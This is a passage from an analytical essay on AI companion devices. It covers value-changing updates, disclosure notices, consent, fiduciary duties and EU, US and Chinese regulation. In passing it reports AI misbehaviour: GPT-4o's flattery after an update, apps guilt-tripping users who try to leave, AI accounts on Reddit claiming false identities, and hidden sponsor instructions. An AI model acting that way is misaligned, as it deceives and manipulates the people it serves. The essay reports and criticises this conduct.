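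The published history is incomplete, however. Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that it was missing one of the lines xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts that month. xAI was updating the history by hand. In April 2026, Willison called Anthropic the only major lab that publishes the prompts of its chat systems, although xAI lists its collection as public. Readers also need proof that a published prompt is the one in use, which is a technical problem.

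OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document about how the company wants its models to behave. According to Neumann and colleagues, it ranks instructions in a "chain of command." Some rules bind everyone, while companies that build on the model can override others. A wearer could read the Model Spec to learn what kinds of instruction a pendant maker may give, but not which instructions the maker has actually given.

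Publishing a companion's prompt reveals only some of the ways a provider can change it, because further training, memory rules and model routing can alter its advice while the prompt stays the same. If OpenAI had published ChatGPT's prompt in April 2025, readers would have seen the emergency edit that reduced GPT-4o's flattery but not the training that caused the flattery.

### What the law requires

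Three laws now in force require disclosures from companion providers. In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. A later amendment postponed only certain obligations, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026). One of them is a duty to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, which systems that were on the market before August must meet by 2 December 2026. A wearer can't see or hear these marks. Companies that breach Article 50 risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

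New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025 and California's SB 243 on 1 January 2026.

| What the provider must disclose | EU, Article 50 | California, SB 243 | New York, Article 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The device is sensing | Only if it recognizes emotions or categorizes people biometrically | No | No |
| The speaker is an AI | Yes, unless this is obvious | If a reasonable person would be misled, and always to known minors | Yes, at the start (at most once a day) and every three hours |
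| Who pays for a recommendation | No | No | No |
| Standing instructions | No | Only details of its protocol on suicide and self-harm | No |
| What has changed | No | No | No |

None of the three laws requires a provider to announce that a companion's behavior has changed. The European Commission's nonbinding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) come closest. For voice systems, the Commission suggests periodic reminders in longer interactions, particularly after "a change of the role of the AI system," but these would only repeat that the speaker is an AI.

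The guidelines are stricter about how providers give notice. The Commission rejects notices that appear only in terms and conditions, and vague words such as "assistant." It considers one prominent notice enough for most systems but expects companions to need periodic reminders, because users may become attached to them. AI agents must also disclose on whose behalf they act. A pendant that emailed the wearer's brother would have to disclose that it was writing for the wearer, but this rule wouldn't require it to tell the wearer that a clinic was paying for a recommendation.

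Article 50 protects bystanders even less. Suppose the pendant infers the brother's mood from his voice. The duty to inform him falls on the "deployer," the person or company using the system under its own authority. People using it privately don't count as deployers, so the wearer is exempt. Unless the provider also counts as a deployer, nobody has to tell the brother.

The American laws have a different weakness, because whether they apply depends on behavior that the provider can change. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025) defines an AI companion as a system that remembers past conversations, asks unprompted emotional questions and sustains a dialogue about personal matters. A provider that changed its pendant so that it stopped asking such questions could argue that the law no longer applied. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the text of SB 243, exempts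 voice-activated speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor produce responses likely to stir emotions. A speaker could lose that exemption if its maker installed a model that did either.

New York's rule also works poorly for devices that are always sensing. If a whole day with a pendant counts as one continuing interaction, a wearer who is awake for 16 hours should get about six notices that the companion isn't human. The rule doesn't require any of these notices to disclose a change in the companion's advice, such as what it tells users about family.

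Other laws fill some of the gap. EU consumer law prohibits misleading omissions about a product's main characteristics, and a 2019 directive on digital content requires sellers to inform consumers about certain modifications. But neither was written with a companion's advice in mind, and a provider could dispute whether either applies to a shift in tone or emphasis.

### A sample notice for the June update

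A useful notice for the pendant's June update could be quite short. The figures in this one are invented:

> From 9 June, your pendant will more often suggest keeping your distance from relatives who drink. In 100 test conversations, the old version suggested getting in touch 70 times and the new version 50 times. We are making this change because some wearers told us the old advice kept them in contact that was hurting them. We don't yet know whether the new advice is better for people. Nobody pays us for this advice, but wearers in our trial used the pendant 4% more, which could increase our income. The advice uses 14 saved notes about your brother, including things he said near the pendant, and we have not told him. You can decline the change by choosing "Keep earlier advice" in Settings, where you can also read or delete the notes.

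Real notices already contain some of these elements. In July 2025, xAI described two faults in Grok 4. One was that the model looked up Musk's views when asked for its own opinion. The company explained what it thought had caused both faults and published the changes to the prompt (Willison). Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) for August announce that Claude's memory now works across more of the company's products. They tell users where to edit or delete each item and explain that topics such as health stay out of memory unless the user opts in.

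The pendant shouldn't read the whole notice aloud. If it did at dinner, everyone at the table would learn that it had stored 14 notes about the brother and what they were about. It could instead say that some of its advice is changing and that the details are on the wearer's phone.

### Overload, vague wording and attackers

Providers retune their models often, so a notice for every change would make each notice less useful. In a pilot study for their interface, Smith and colleagues found that people rarely used a panel that listed every manipulative tactic, and some found it overwhelming. Participants preferred short tags with more detail one click away.

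A provider could do the same by sending a notice only when an update changes whose interests the companion serves, uses stored information in a new way, or shifts its advice by more than a set amount. Smaller changes could go in a log, but a provider could then make a large change in small steps. If the threshold were ten percentage points, four updates of five points each could take the pendant from 70 suggestions in 100 to 50 without a notice. To prevent this, the provider should compare each new version with the one described in its last notice to that wearer, not with the previous release.

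Vague wording is harder to prevent. "We've improved how your pendant supports healthy relationships" could describe the June update or one that did the opposite. Before-and-after figures make this evasion harder, but a provider could still pick test conversations that hide the change, so it should choose them before developing the update and publish examples.

Even an honest provider can't announce a change it doesn't know about. A notice written before OpenAI's April 2025 update, for example, would not have mentioned the flattery it caused. A provider that discovers such an effect should immediately send a correction to users, including those who liked the new behavior.

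The security objection is much stronger against publishing full prompts than against this notice. Knowing that a pendant recommends fewer phone calls doesn't help anyone break into it. If an update blocks malicious instructions hidden in emails, the provider can, without revealing which patterns the pendant looks for, announce that it may now ignore parts of some messages. A provider might label an awkward change a security matter to avoid explaining it, but it can still describe the effect on advice while keeping the method secret.

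Attackers could also send fake notices. A message that offers to restore a companion's old personality would tempt the people who miss it most, and a fake "decline" button could collect their passwords or saved notes. Providers should put genuine notices only inside the app, never ask for a password to decline a change, and leave links out of any email about an update.

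## Consent to a product that keeps changing

A wearer who gets a notice like this one can decline the June update. Without that option, the provider has to rely on what the wearer accepted when setting up the pendant, typically terms that let the company update its product as it sees fit. Whether that acceptance covers the update depends on what makes consent valid. Medical ethics and data protection law largely agree on four conditions:

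- informed: the person understands what they are agreeing to and what it is likely to mean for them
- specific: the agreement covers a particular thing, so a yes to saving notes isn't also a yes to advertising
- voluntary: the person can refuse without pressure or penalty
- revocable: the person can change their mind later

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also requires consent to be unambiguous, so silence or a pre-ticked box doesn't count. The rest of this section covers only the wearer's consent, because the brother has agreed to nothing and the wearer can't agree for him.

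### Why one agreement doesn't cover every later update

The argument against relying on the original terms combines familiar points about consent and has no single author:

1. Consent covers only what a person could understand when giving it.
2. When the wearer accepts the terms, nobody can tell them what values the companion will have later.
3. So accepting the terms isn't consent to those values.

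The second step is hard to dispute, because even the provider may not know how an update will change the companion's behavior. OpenAI, for example, didn't foresee how much its April 2025 update would make ChatGPT flatter people.

The first step is too strong, because people validly consent to uncertain outcomes all the time. A surgical patient doesn't know whether the wound will become infected, but does know what the surgeon is trying to do, which complications can occur and roughly how likely they are. A wearer who accepts "we may update our services" knows none of this about future updates. A better version is that consent covers only outcomes within a range the person could understand. The argument then still rules out blanket consent, but it allows people to agree in advance to a limited set of changes.

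Medical biobanks store tissue samples for decades, for use in studies that nobody has designed yet. Many ask donors for "broad consent" to future research of a described kind. An ethics committee reviews each study, and donors can withdraw. A pendant's provider could similarly ask wearers to accept future updates that fix faults or adjust the companion's manner, but not updates that change whose interests it serves. The comparison is weakest on review, because the provider would be judging its own updates.

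### Doctors and ordinary software

Many people would reply that open-ended relationships are normal. A patient may keep the same doctor for twenty years while the doctor's opinions change, and hardly anyone reads the release notes when their word processor is updated.

Choosing a doctor isn't consent to whatever the doctor later recommends. The doctor asks again before an operation or a new drug, and between those requests has a professional duty to act in the patient's interest.

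Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, discusses AI systems that help doctors make decisions. Two patients with identical symptoms might get different diagnoses because the hospital updated its software between their visits. Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for cases where even experts can't explain why the new version answers differently from the old one. Hatherley considers a similar objection, that human experts also change their advice without explanation, and replies that people can answer questions about why they changed their advice, that small updates can alter an AI system's output dramatically, and that one system can affect millions of decisions.

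The first of these differences may be larger than it looks with a companion, even though the wearer can ask the pendant why it now recommends fewer phone calls. The pendant will answer fluently, but the answer may be a fabrication because a new model has no dependable access to how the old one arrived at its advice.

Informed consent is possible despite update opacity. Patients can consent to a drug whose mechanism nobody understands if trials have shown what it does. Similarly, a wearer could accept the June update based on test results, without knowing why the new weights produce them. The provider would have to run the tests, and the wearer's consent would cover only the kinds of effects the tests measured.

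Many updates to an AI companion are like updates to ordinary software. The provider does not need to ask the wearer before improving the battery life or speeding up transcription. A word processor's owner can see that a menu has moved and judge whether the change is an improvement. A change in a companion's advice about, for example, the wearer's brother is harder to judge, because people usually ask for advice when they are unsure. Few people would think that by accepting updates in general they had agreed to let a word processor change the meaning of their letters.

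### American cases on changing the terms afterwards

American regulators have mostly dealt with a narrower problem, in which a company rewrites its privacy policy and applies the new version to information it already holds. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) first challenged this in 2004, in a case against Gateway Learning, the seller of the Hooked on Phonics reading products. Gateway had promised not to sell, rent or lend customers' information without their explicit consent. According to the FTC, in April 2003 it began renting their names, addresses and phone numbers to marketers, along with their children's age ranges and gender. That June it rewrote the policy to permit sharing and, without contacting earlier customers, continued until 1 July to rent the information it had collected under the old promise.

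The FTC charged that the original promises were false, that applying the new policy to old information was unfair, and that failing to announce the change as promised was deceptive. Howard Beales, then head of its consumer protection bureau, said, "You can change the rules but not after the game has been played." In an analysis of the settlement, the FTC (2004) set a fairly low bar for substantial injury to consumers by counting unwanted direct mail.

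The FTC's final order in *In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp* (2004) required the company to give up the $4,608 it had earned. It also barred Gateway from applying material policy changes to information it had already collected without "opt-in" consent from the people concerned. The case is a limited precedent because Gateway settled without admitting that it had broken the law, so no court tested the FTC's theory. The order also bound only Gateway and was set to end in September 2024.

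The FTC made a similar allegation against a genetic testing company in 2023. In February 2024, FTC staff warned that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it starts using customers' data to train AI and tells them only through a quiet, retroactive change to its terms. They added that customers may have no recourse when switching services is difficult. The staff statement described existing law and did not create a new rule.

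A provider that promised in March to keep its notes private, then passed them to a sponsor in June, would be repeating what Gateway did. The update about relatives who drink is harder to challenge as a broken promise, because the notes stay where they are and the provider may never have promised anything about its advice. Friend is more exposed than most companies because it has publicly pledged not to fundamentally change a companion, and the FTC can treat a broken promise as deception. But the pledge is vague, which would make such a case difficult. Treating broken promises as deception also gives providers an unfortunate incentive to promise less.

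### Purpose and withdrawal under EU law

The GDPR protects people even if the company has promised nothing. A company must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not then use it in a way that is incompatible with them. If it wants to use the data for a new purpose without consent or a specific legal basis, it has to consider:

- how closely the old and new purposes are linked
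- the context in which it collected the data, including its relationship with the people concerned
- whether the data is sensitive, as health data is
- what the new use could mean for those people
- what safeguards it has, such as encryption

The June update's new purpose is fairly close to the old one, since remembering family news and giving family advice both concern the wearer's relatives. The other factors mostly count against the provider. The notes came from a family dinner, they concern the brother's health, and the new advice could lead the wearer to avoid him, which encryption wouldn't prevent. If the provider described the notes in March as a memory aid, the new use is probably incompatible. If it described the purpose as "personal assistance", it could argue that the purpose hasn't changed. But such a broad purpose is itself risky, because European regulators advised in 2013 that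 phrases such as "improving users' experience" are usually too vague.

The GDPR also lets people withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier uses of the data unlawful. But the right applies only where the provider relied on consent, and a provider can often claim instead that it needs the data to fulfill its contract with the wearer. The wearer then has no consent to withdraw and may have to cancel the service to stop the processing.

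Luka, the maker of Replika, cited its contract with users as the legal basis for processing their conversations. For developing its model, it claimed a "legitimate interest", a basis that requires the company to weigh its interests against those of the people concerned. It also told the Italian data protection authority that users gave explicit consent by spontaneously sharing sensitive information. That claim is weak, because a user who tells a chatbot about an illness hasn't explicitly agreed to how the company will use that information.

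Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) concerns Replika mainly as it stood on 2 February 2023. At that time, Luka's privacy policy gave three grounds for using data: the service needed it, the user had consented, or the law otherwise authorized it. The authority objected that Luka had not linked any of these grounds to a particular use. The policy also did not distinguish between using data for conversation and using it to develop models. For model development, Luka used people's reactions to messages, their satisfaction ratings and snippets of their chats. Luka said it first removed anything that identified a person.

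Someone who agrees to a conversation with a companion hasn't also agreed to let the provider use that conversation to retune the companion, which would shape what it later tells them and everyone else.

Garante privacy fined Luka €5 million, according to its press release *AI* (2025). Luka's appeal was pending when the authority announced the fine. The authority left open whether contract and legitimate interest were valid legal grounds, and started a separate inquiry into how Luka trained the model. The violations it found concerned legal grounds, transparency and age checks, not the removal of erotic role-play that same month. The case therefore offers little to a user who complains that a companion's behavior has changed.

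### Whether attached users can refuse

*Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (Eom, Renner and Chinn, 2026) treats refusal as a practical problem as well as a legal one. The authors interviewed 20 people who had used AI companions for between four months and five years. Many could describe the risks clearly but kept using their companions. One knew they were emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and recalled the shock when GPT-4o disappeared. Another said most users "can't really give full consent" because they don't know what data companies track. Eom and colleagues conclude that people who depend on a companion and know little about its maker's practices may be unable to consent meaningfully.

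Some users also lack alternatives. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) followed 18 adults in the United States who used chatbots for emotional support. Several had lost access to therapy or couldn't afford it, and one who relied on a chatbot to talk through their feelings wished they had a person instead. The researchers describe these participants' continued use as a constrained choice.

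Neither attachment nor a lack of alternatives is enough to invalidate consent. People in love can freely decide to move abroad for a partner, and a patient can consent to the only drug that works. Consent is less clearly voluntary when the provider decides what people lose by refusing. If wearers can reject a sponsor only by giving up the pendant and two years of shared memories, the provider is using their attachment to get them to agree to something the companion doesn't need. The GDPR supports this distinction, since it doesn't treat consent as free if people can't refuse without detriment, and treats it as suspect when a company makes a service conditional on data uses that the service doesn't require.

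The interviews can't show how common the problem is, because Eom and colleagues recruited from online companion communities, where few people who have left are found. Even in this group, one person had deleted a companion after two or three weeks because it kept introducing a sexual fetish. Some who were less attached to a particular platform would consider switching, especially if they could take their history with them.

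Companion apps may pressure users who try to leave. Julian De Freitas, who studied how six companion apps respond to goodbyes, told the Harvard Gazette in *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025) that a goodbye is a "voluntary signal" that the user is about to go. A provider that earns money from engagement has an incentive to delay the user at that moment. Wearers therefore shouldn't have to tell the pendant that they are withdrawing consent. A switch in the phone app, which the companion can't respond to, would be safer.

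In *No Time to Say Goodbye* (2026), a short paper that Do and colleagues summarize, Kim and colleagues compared sudden and announced endings to an immersive interaction with an AI. People who got a warning felt less loss, and the difference was greater among those who were more attached. This supports giving notice before a companion changes or closes, though the experiment didn't test a change of values or measure freedom to refuse. A warning could make a change less painful without making the wearer any more able to reject it.

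### Five options and three updates

A provider could ask wearers for new consent, let them choose between versions, delay a change, let them export their data, or let them delete the companion's memory. How well each option works varies greatly across three updates to the pendant: a fix for a security hole that lets strangers read transcripts, a blunter tone, and the introduction of recommendations that a clinic pays for.

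| Option | Security fix | Blunter tone | New sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh consent | Unsuitable, since refusal leaves the hole open | Reasonable for a large change, tiresome for small ones | Necessary |
| Choice of version | Works if every version gets the fix | Works well | Works if one version has no sponsor |
| Grace period | Unsuitable, since attackers can use the delay | Useful for comparing the two tones | Only postpones the problem |
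| Export | No help | Helps those who want to leave | Helps those who want to leave |
| Deletion of memory | Leaves less for strangers to read | Little help | Protects old confidences, not new ones |

Security fixes should install automatically. The wearer's original agreement can cover them because their purpose is clear and their scope is narrow. Refusing one would also expose other people's secrets, such as a brother's, along with the wearer's own. But the provider shouldn't bundle other changes with a fix, such as sponsored content, because agreeing to protection from intruders doesn't mean agreeing to those changes.

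If the provider asked for consent to all other changes, consent would soon become a formality. Hatherley doubts that developers could even document a system's changes properly if they updated it every other day. Asking about major updates is less of a problem, since at the pace OpenAI set with GPT-4o, a wearer would be asked about once every ten weeks. The provider could limit its requests to updates that go beyond what the wearer agreed to in advance.

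When an update changes a companion's tone, letting users choose between versions suits them best. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* covers a study of the protests over GPT-4o's removal. About 27% of the posts showed signs of attachment to the model, but the study identified the loss of choice between models as the decisive trigger. But keeping old versions available costs money, and a provider that licenses its model may not be able to do so for long.

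The provider should also check that an update meant to change the companion's tone changes nothing else. Hatherley discusses a compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. If the old version was right in 80 of 100 tests and the new one is right in 76 of those 80, the score is 95%. There is no agreed correct answer to whether someone should ring a brother, so for a companion the provider would have to measure how often the two versions give the same advice. If the blunter pendant also recommends fewer phone calls, its advice has changed as well as its tone.

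A grace period helps most if the wearer can use both versions during it, because otherwise they can only wait for the switch. Some support should continue after the switch. In the Reddit data that Do and colleagues analyzed, the extra loneliness after disruptions without practical help faded at a rate that would erase it in about ten days, so the first days probably matter most.

Wearers can more realistically refuse a change if they can export their data, but the exported file contains only the conversations, not the model that produced the companion's side of them. The file may also disclose the brother's relapse to a second company, so wearers should be able to leave out notes about other people. Wearers who don't want to move their companion may still want a proper ending. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) found that no major platform had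 deliberately designed such an ending. It proposes giving users explicit closure and directing them toward other people instead of another companion.

Deleting the pendant's memory is the only option of the five that directly benefits the brother. In the EU, he could request deletion himself if he knew the notes existed. For the wearer, deletion is a poor way to refuse a sponsor, because it destroys much of what makes the companion useful and doesn't stop the clinic from influencing the next conversation.

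The provider should get fresh consent for each new sponsor and keep sponsorship off until the wearer accepts it. It is harder to decide whether the provider, which has to cover its costs, may charge wearers who refuse. A fee disclosed before purchase is an ordinary price, but one introduced after two years puts more pressure on wearers, because they would be paying to keep a companion they have come to depend on. A provider that might need sponsors later should state the price of an unsponsored version before it sells the pendant.

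## Duties on the provider that do not depend on consent

A surgeon must act in the patient's interest even after the patient signs a consent form. Many professions that handle other people's secrets have a similar duty, because a client can agree to the relationship without being able to judge each decision made in it. If companion providers had such a duty, some changes to a companion's values would be wrong even if the wearer had accepted them.

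### What doctors and lawyers owe

The law calls people, such as doctors, lawyers and trustees, fiduciaries if others entrust them with power and can't easily check how they use it. Their duty of loyalty forbids them to put their own interests, or anyone else's, ahead of the client's. A lawyer can't represent both sides of a lawsuit, and a doctor shouldn't choose a drug because its maker pays for prescriptions. Fiduciaries also owe a duty of care, which requires them to be competent and well informed.

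*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) gives two common justifications for these duties. First, clients are vulnerable to the experts they rely on. Second, no contract can specify in advance everything an expert should do, so the law fills the gaps with a general standard. A wearer's agreement to future updates has similar gaps.

A person can breach a duty of loyalty without causing harm. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, gives the example of a trustee who invests the trust's money in a venture from which she personally profits. She has breached her duty even if the venture succeeds, because the beneficiary was entitled to a decision free of that conflict of interest. By the same reasoning, a provider that takes a clinic's money to have its companion recommend the clinic would be disloyal even if the clinic were the best in town.

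The law doesn't clearly treat companion providers as fiduciaries. Lange argues that they are fiduciaries in the moral sense, because a company can undertake to act for someone through the design of its product. A pendant that sounds attentive and concerned encourages its wearer to rely on it, regardless of the terms of service. On this view, the provider of a pendant sold as a friend has the same kind of duties as the provider of a note-taking device, but heavier ones.

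### Proposals for a duty of loyalty

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, argued in *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (2014) that companies such as Facebook and Google should owe their users fiduciary duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. In a 2016 article, he and Jonathan Zittrain gave the example of a map service that recommends a route as the best because a pancake chain has paid to have drivers pass its restaurant. Balkin's duties would forbid this, and they would forbid an AI pendant from presenting a paid recommendation as honest advice. But he didn't want to end advertising based on people's behavior, so a labeled advertisement would probably be allowed.

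Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, object that the directors of such companies already owe duties to shareholders, and what is good for users is often bad for shareholders. In a post introducing a symposium on the essay, they add that a company whose only paying customers are advertisers has little reason to put users first. They fear that the fiduciary label would distract lawmakers from what they see as the real problems, Facebook's business model and market dominance.

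Directors must obey the law even when it costs shareholders money, and Benthall and Shekman point out that a statutory duty to users would be one more legal constraint of that kind, which answers part of this objection. Directors' existing duties are not a substitute for such a statute. Serwin, Richards and colleagues argue in *Corporate Law’s Duty of Data Loyalty* that Delaware law already requires directors to handle data responsibly, but directors owe this duty to the corporation, so neither the wearer nor the brother could invoke it.

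The comparison with doctors also fits companion providers better than it fit Facebook. Khan and Pozen argue that professionals need sensitive information to give individual judgments, whereas a social network merely connects people. A pendant that advises its wearer about a brother gives something like an individual judgment, and the wearer has paid for the device. The comparison becomes weaker if the provider adds sponsors, because its position is then closer to Facebook's.

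*A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (Richards and Hartzog, 2020) proposes a duty that would forbid companies to design digital tools or process data in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. Because the duty covers design, it would apply to a system prompt even if no data were transferred. It extends only as far as people have exposed themselves to the company, so a pendant's maker would not be responsible for its wearer's pension. *The Surprising Virtues of Data Loyalty* (Richards and Hartzog, 2022) proposes adding specific rules in five areas, one of which is influencing people.

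Benthall and Shekman turn the duty into a procedure for engineers, based partly on contextual integrity. The designer asks what social context the system works in, who its principals are (the people it must serve), and how to assess and combine their interests. The designer needs these answers to judge whether the system is loyal and careful. The procedure would rule out some ways of training a model. In their hypothetical, a social media company defends an addictive product by arguing that engagement shows what users want. Benthall and Shekman suggest that a court could apply a "prudent user rule" and find the company negligent for ignoring research on addiction.

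Lange would go further and require a provider to remove a conflict of interest if it can, keep the conflict from affecting its decisions if it can't, and stop the activity if it can do neither. A financial adviser's commission is separate from the advice, but when a provider trains a model to keep people talking, its commercial interest becomes part of how the model gives advice, and the two are hard to separate with current methods. Taken literally, Lange's rule could require some companies to stop training their assistants on retention data.

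### The EU ban on manipulation

A ban on manipulation restricts the means of influence and doesn't ask whom the provider serves. Article 5 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025, and breaches carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Its main ban on manipulation has five elements, and a regulator must establish all of them:

1. **An AI system.** Someone places it on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
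2. **A technique.** The system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
3. **Distortion.** The aim or the effect is to materially distort behavior by appreciably impairing a person's ability to make an informed decision.
4. **A different decision.** The person decides something they would not otherwise have decided.
5. **Harm.** The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person, another person or a group.

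A provider can't rely on good intentions to avoid the EU AI Act's ban on manipulative AI. The ban refers to "purposefully" manipulative techniques, which seems to exempt accidents such as the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. But the ban's third element can be met when a technique has the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, even if that wasn't the aim. The European Commission's nonbinding guidelines of February 2025 also cover manipulative techniques that a system learned in training without anyone intending it.

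Harm is the hardest element to prove. The Act's preamble includes harm that accumulates over time, which helps in cases about companions, but it does not treat ordinary lawful advertising as manipulation in itself. Even extensive deception can fall short of the Act's threshold of significant harm. Between November 2024 and March 2025, for example, University of Zurich researchers secretly ran AI accounts in a Reddit debating forum. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) found that 43% of the 1,532 comments claimed an identity or personal experience, such as having worked as a trauma counselor. These claims were plainly deceptive, and some readers reported changing their minds, but it would be difficult to show that changing their minds in an online debate had caused them significant harm.

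A related ban in the same article covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a "specific social or economic situation". It applies even if the system uses no hidden or deceptive technique, but it has the same thresholds of material distortion and significant harm. A wearer who can't afford therapy might count as vulnerable under this ban, but it is less clear that a lonely or grieving wearer would.

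### China's rules on humanlike AI

China regulates AI companions directly through the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services, which five government agencies issued on 10 April 2026 and which took effect on 15 July. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the measures cover services that simulate a human personality to provide ongoing emotional interaction, but probably don't apply to providers based abroad.

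The full text, available in Japanese as City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), contains several duties that restrict what a provider may do to its users:

- It may not pander to users so much that they become dependent or addicted and their real relationships suffer (Article 8).
- It may not use psychological manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their rights and interests (Article 8).
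- It may not make replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing dependence a goal of the service (Article 10).
- It must stop promptly when a user asks to leave, including by voice, and may not hold the user back by continuing the conversation (Article 19).

The rule about goals is unusual because it covers what the provider is trying to achieve, so a regulator could apply it to an internal target before anyone was hurt. Providers must also assess safety when new technology significantly changes the service. This would cover some retunings, but it might not cover a change of tone made with existing technology.

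The fines are small. If no other law sets a penalty, a provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, faces a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or up to 200,000 yuan if it has harmed someone's life or health. Regulators can also order it to stop the service, which would matter more to a large company. It is unclear exactly which products the rules cover, since work assistants are exempt if they don't offer continuing emotional interaction. Dong and Wang's *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026), published in a Chinese social science journal, criticizes the definitions and proposes separate duties for direct and indirect providers, which would help with a pendant whose maker licenses its model from another company.

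### American companion laws and the FTC inquiry

The American companion laws mostly require disclosure, and their other duties concern emergencies and children. New York requires companion providers to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. California's SB 243 also requires a protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm. Providers must take reasonable measures to keep a companion from showing sexually explicit images to users they know are minors or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. People injured by a violation of the California law can sue for at least $1,000. An early version of the bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep people using a chatbot, but legislators removed that provision.

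Two other measures come closer to a duty of loyalty. Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots forbids suppliers from using what a person tells the chatbot to choose which outside products to advertise to that person. Washington's House Bill 2225 (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, targets manipulative engagement techniques, such as a chatbot acting distressed when somebody tries to end the conversation. But Washington's protection applies only to minors, and Utah's law wouldn't cover a pendant that its maker doesn't present as a source of mental health support.

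On 11 September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about companion chatbots. It asked how the companies make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm, particularly to children. The FTC used its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law, so the orders didn't require any company to change its product.

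The inquiry doesn't seem to have produced a public report by early December 2026. That isn't unusually slow, since a similar study of social media and video services took from December 2020 to September 2024. Meanwhile, the FTC can act against any business practice that causes substantial injury, if consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury and the benefits don't outweigh it. That test doesn't depend on consent, but unlike a duty of loyalty, it requires injury.

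### Three retunings

Suppose the provider changes the pendant so that it recommends a clinic that pays for referrals, leans toward a political party, or makes conversations harder to end.

| | Sponsor | Political party | Harder to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of loyalty | Breach, even if the clinic is good | Breach if the party pays; otherwise disputed | Breach, even without harm |
| EU, Article 5 | Banned only if the pendant manipulates or deceives and significant harm is likely | Rarely banned, because harm is hard to show | Banned only if the harm becomes significant |
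| China | Allowed, unless manipulation leads to a harmful decision | Depends on the party and its message | Banned |
| US companion laws | Mostly silent | Silent | Mostly silent for adults |

In the clinic case, the rules differ on whether harm and consent matter. The shopping experiment showed that secret instructions can greatly increase sales of sponsored products, which is evidence of distorted choices. But a wearer who ends up at a decent clinic hasn't suffered significant harm, so Article 5 probably doesn't apply. China's rules would require clear consent before the provider gives the wearer's conversations to the clinic, but they don't forbid the sponsorship. A duty of loyalty, at least in Lange's version, does forbid it unless the provider can keep the payment from affecting the advice. The wearer's consent might not be enough, because Benthall and Shekman want the consent itself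 to serve the wearer's interests.

Versions of the duty of loyalty differ in how they treat a companion's political leaning. If a party pays for the leaning, this is another sponsorship. But if the founder simply believes in the party and makes no money from the change, it is hard to show that the provider has put its own interests first, or that voting for the party would be bad for the wearer. Lange addresses this case with a separate duty of good faith, which limits the reasons for which a fiduciary may use its power. A trustee who lets her ideology drive the trust's investments breaches this duty even if the investments do well.

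European law leaves much of this steering unregulated. The AI Act classes systems intended to influence elections or voting as high-risk, which adds duties but does not ban the systems. As Tsirtsis and colleagues point out, influencing votes isn't the declared purpose of ordinary AI features, and a provider is unlikely to declare it for a pendant. EU rules on risks to civic debate place their heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users.

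China's rules forbid content that incites subversion or goes against "socialist core values", so they restrict some political leanings and may encourage others. In the United States, a law against political bias in a companion would probably face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Balkin argued, in a passage quoted by the privacy law blog TeachPrivacy, that the Constitution allows somewhat more regulation of information fiduciaries than of other speakers. Khan and Pozen doubt that the current Supreme Court would agree.

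Loyalty and Article 5 differ most clearly when the provider makes the pendant harder to leave. If the pendant responds to "good night" with a guilt trip, the wearer may lose ten minutes of sleep. The guilt trip is disloyal from the first evening because the extra time benefits the provider, but it causes the significant harm that Article 5 requires only if it continues for months and damages the wearer's health or friendships. China's Article 19 does not require proof of harm. For an always-listening device, an order to stop the service arguably means turning off the microphone, which would also protect the brother.

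American law is stricter about obstacles to cancelling a subscription than about obstacles to ending a conversation. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations that it had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made it hard to cancel. A provider might face similar questions if its pendant begged wearers not to cancel, but probably not if it begged them to keep talking.

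### Deciding what is in the wearer's interest

A loyal provider has to know what the wearer's interest is, and people disagree about their own. Benthall and Shekman describe a version of this problem in mathematical terms. Suppose that a difficult phone call to the brother would cost the wearer 5 units of comfort tonight and bring 8 units of benefit in a year. Its value is

−5 + 8β

where β is the weight the wearer gives to next year, from 0 to 1. An impatient wearer with β = 0.5 gets −1 and shouldn't call. With β = 0.9 the value is +2.2, so the call is worthwhile. Benthall and Shekman suggest that a system could learn what someone values from their behavior, then advise them as if they were more patient. A good financial adviser does something similar, but the choice of β is a judgment about how the wearer ought to live.

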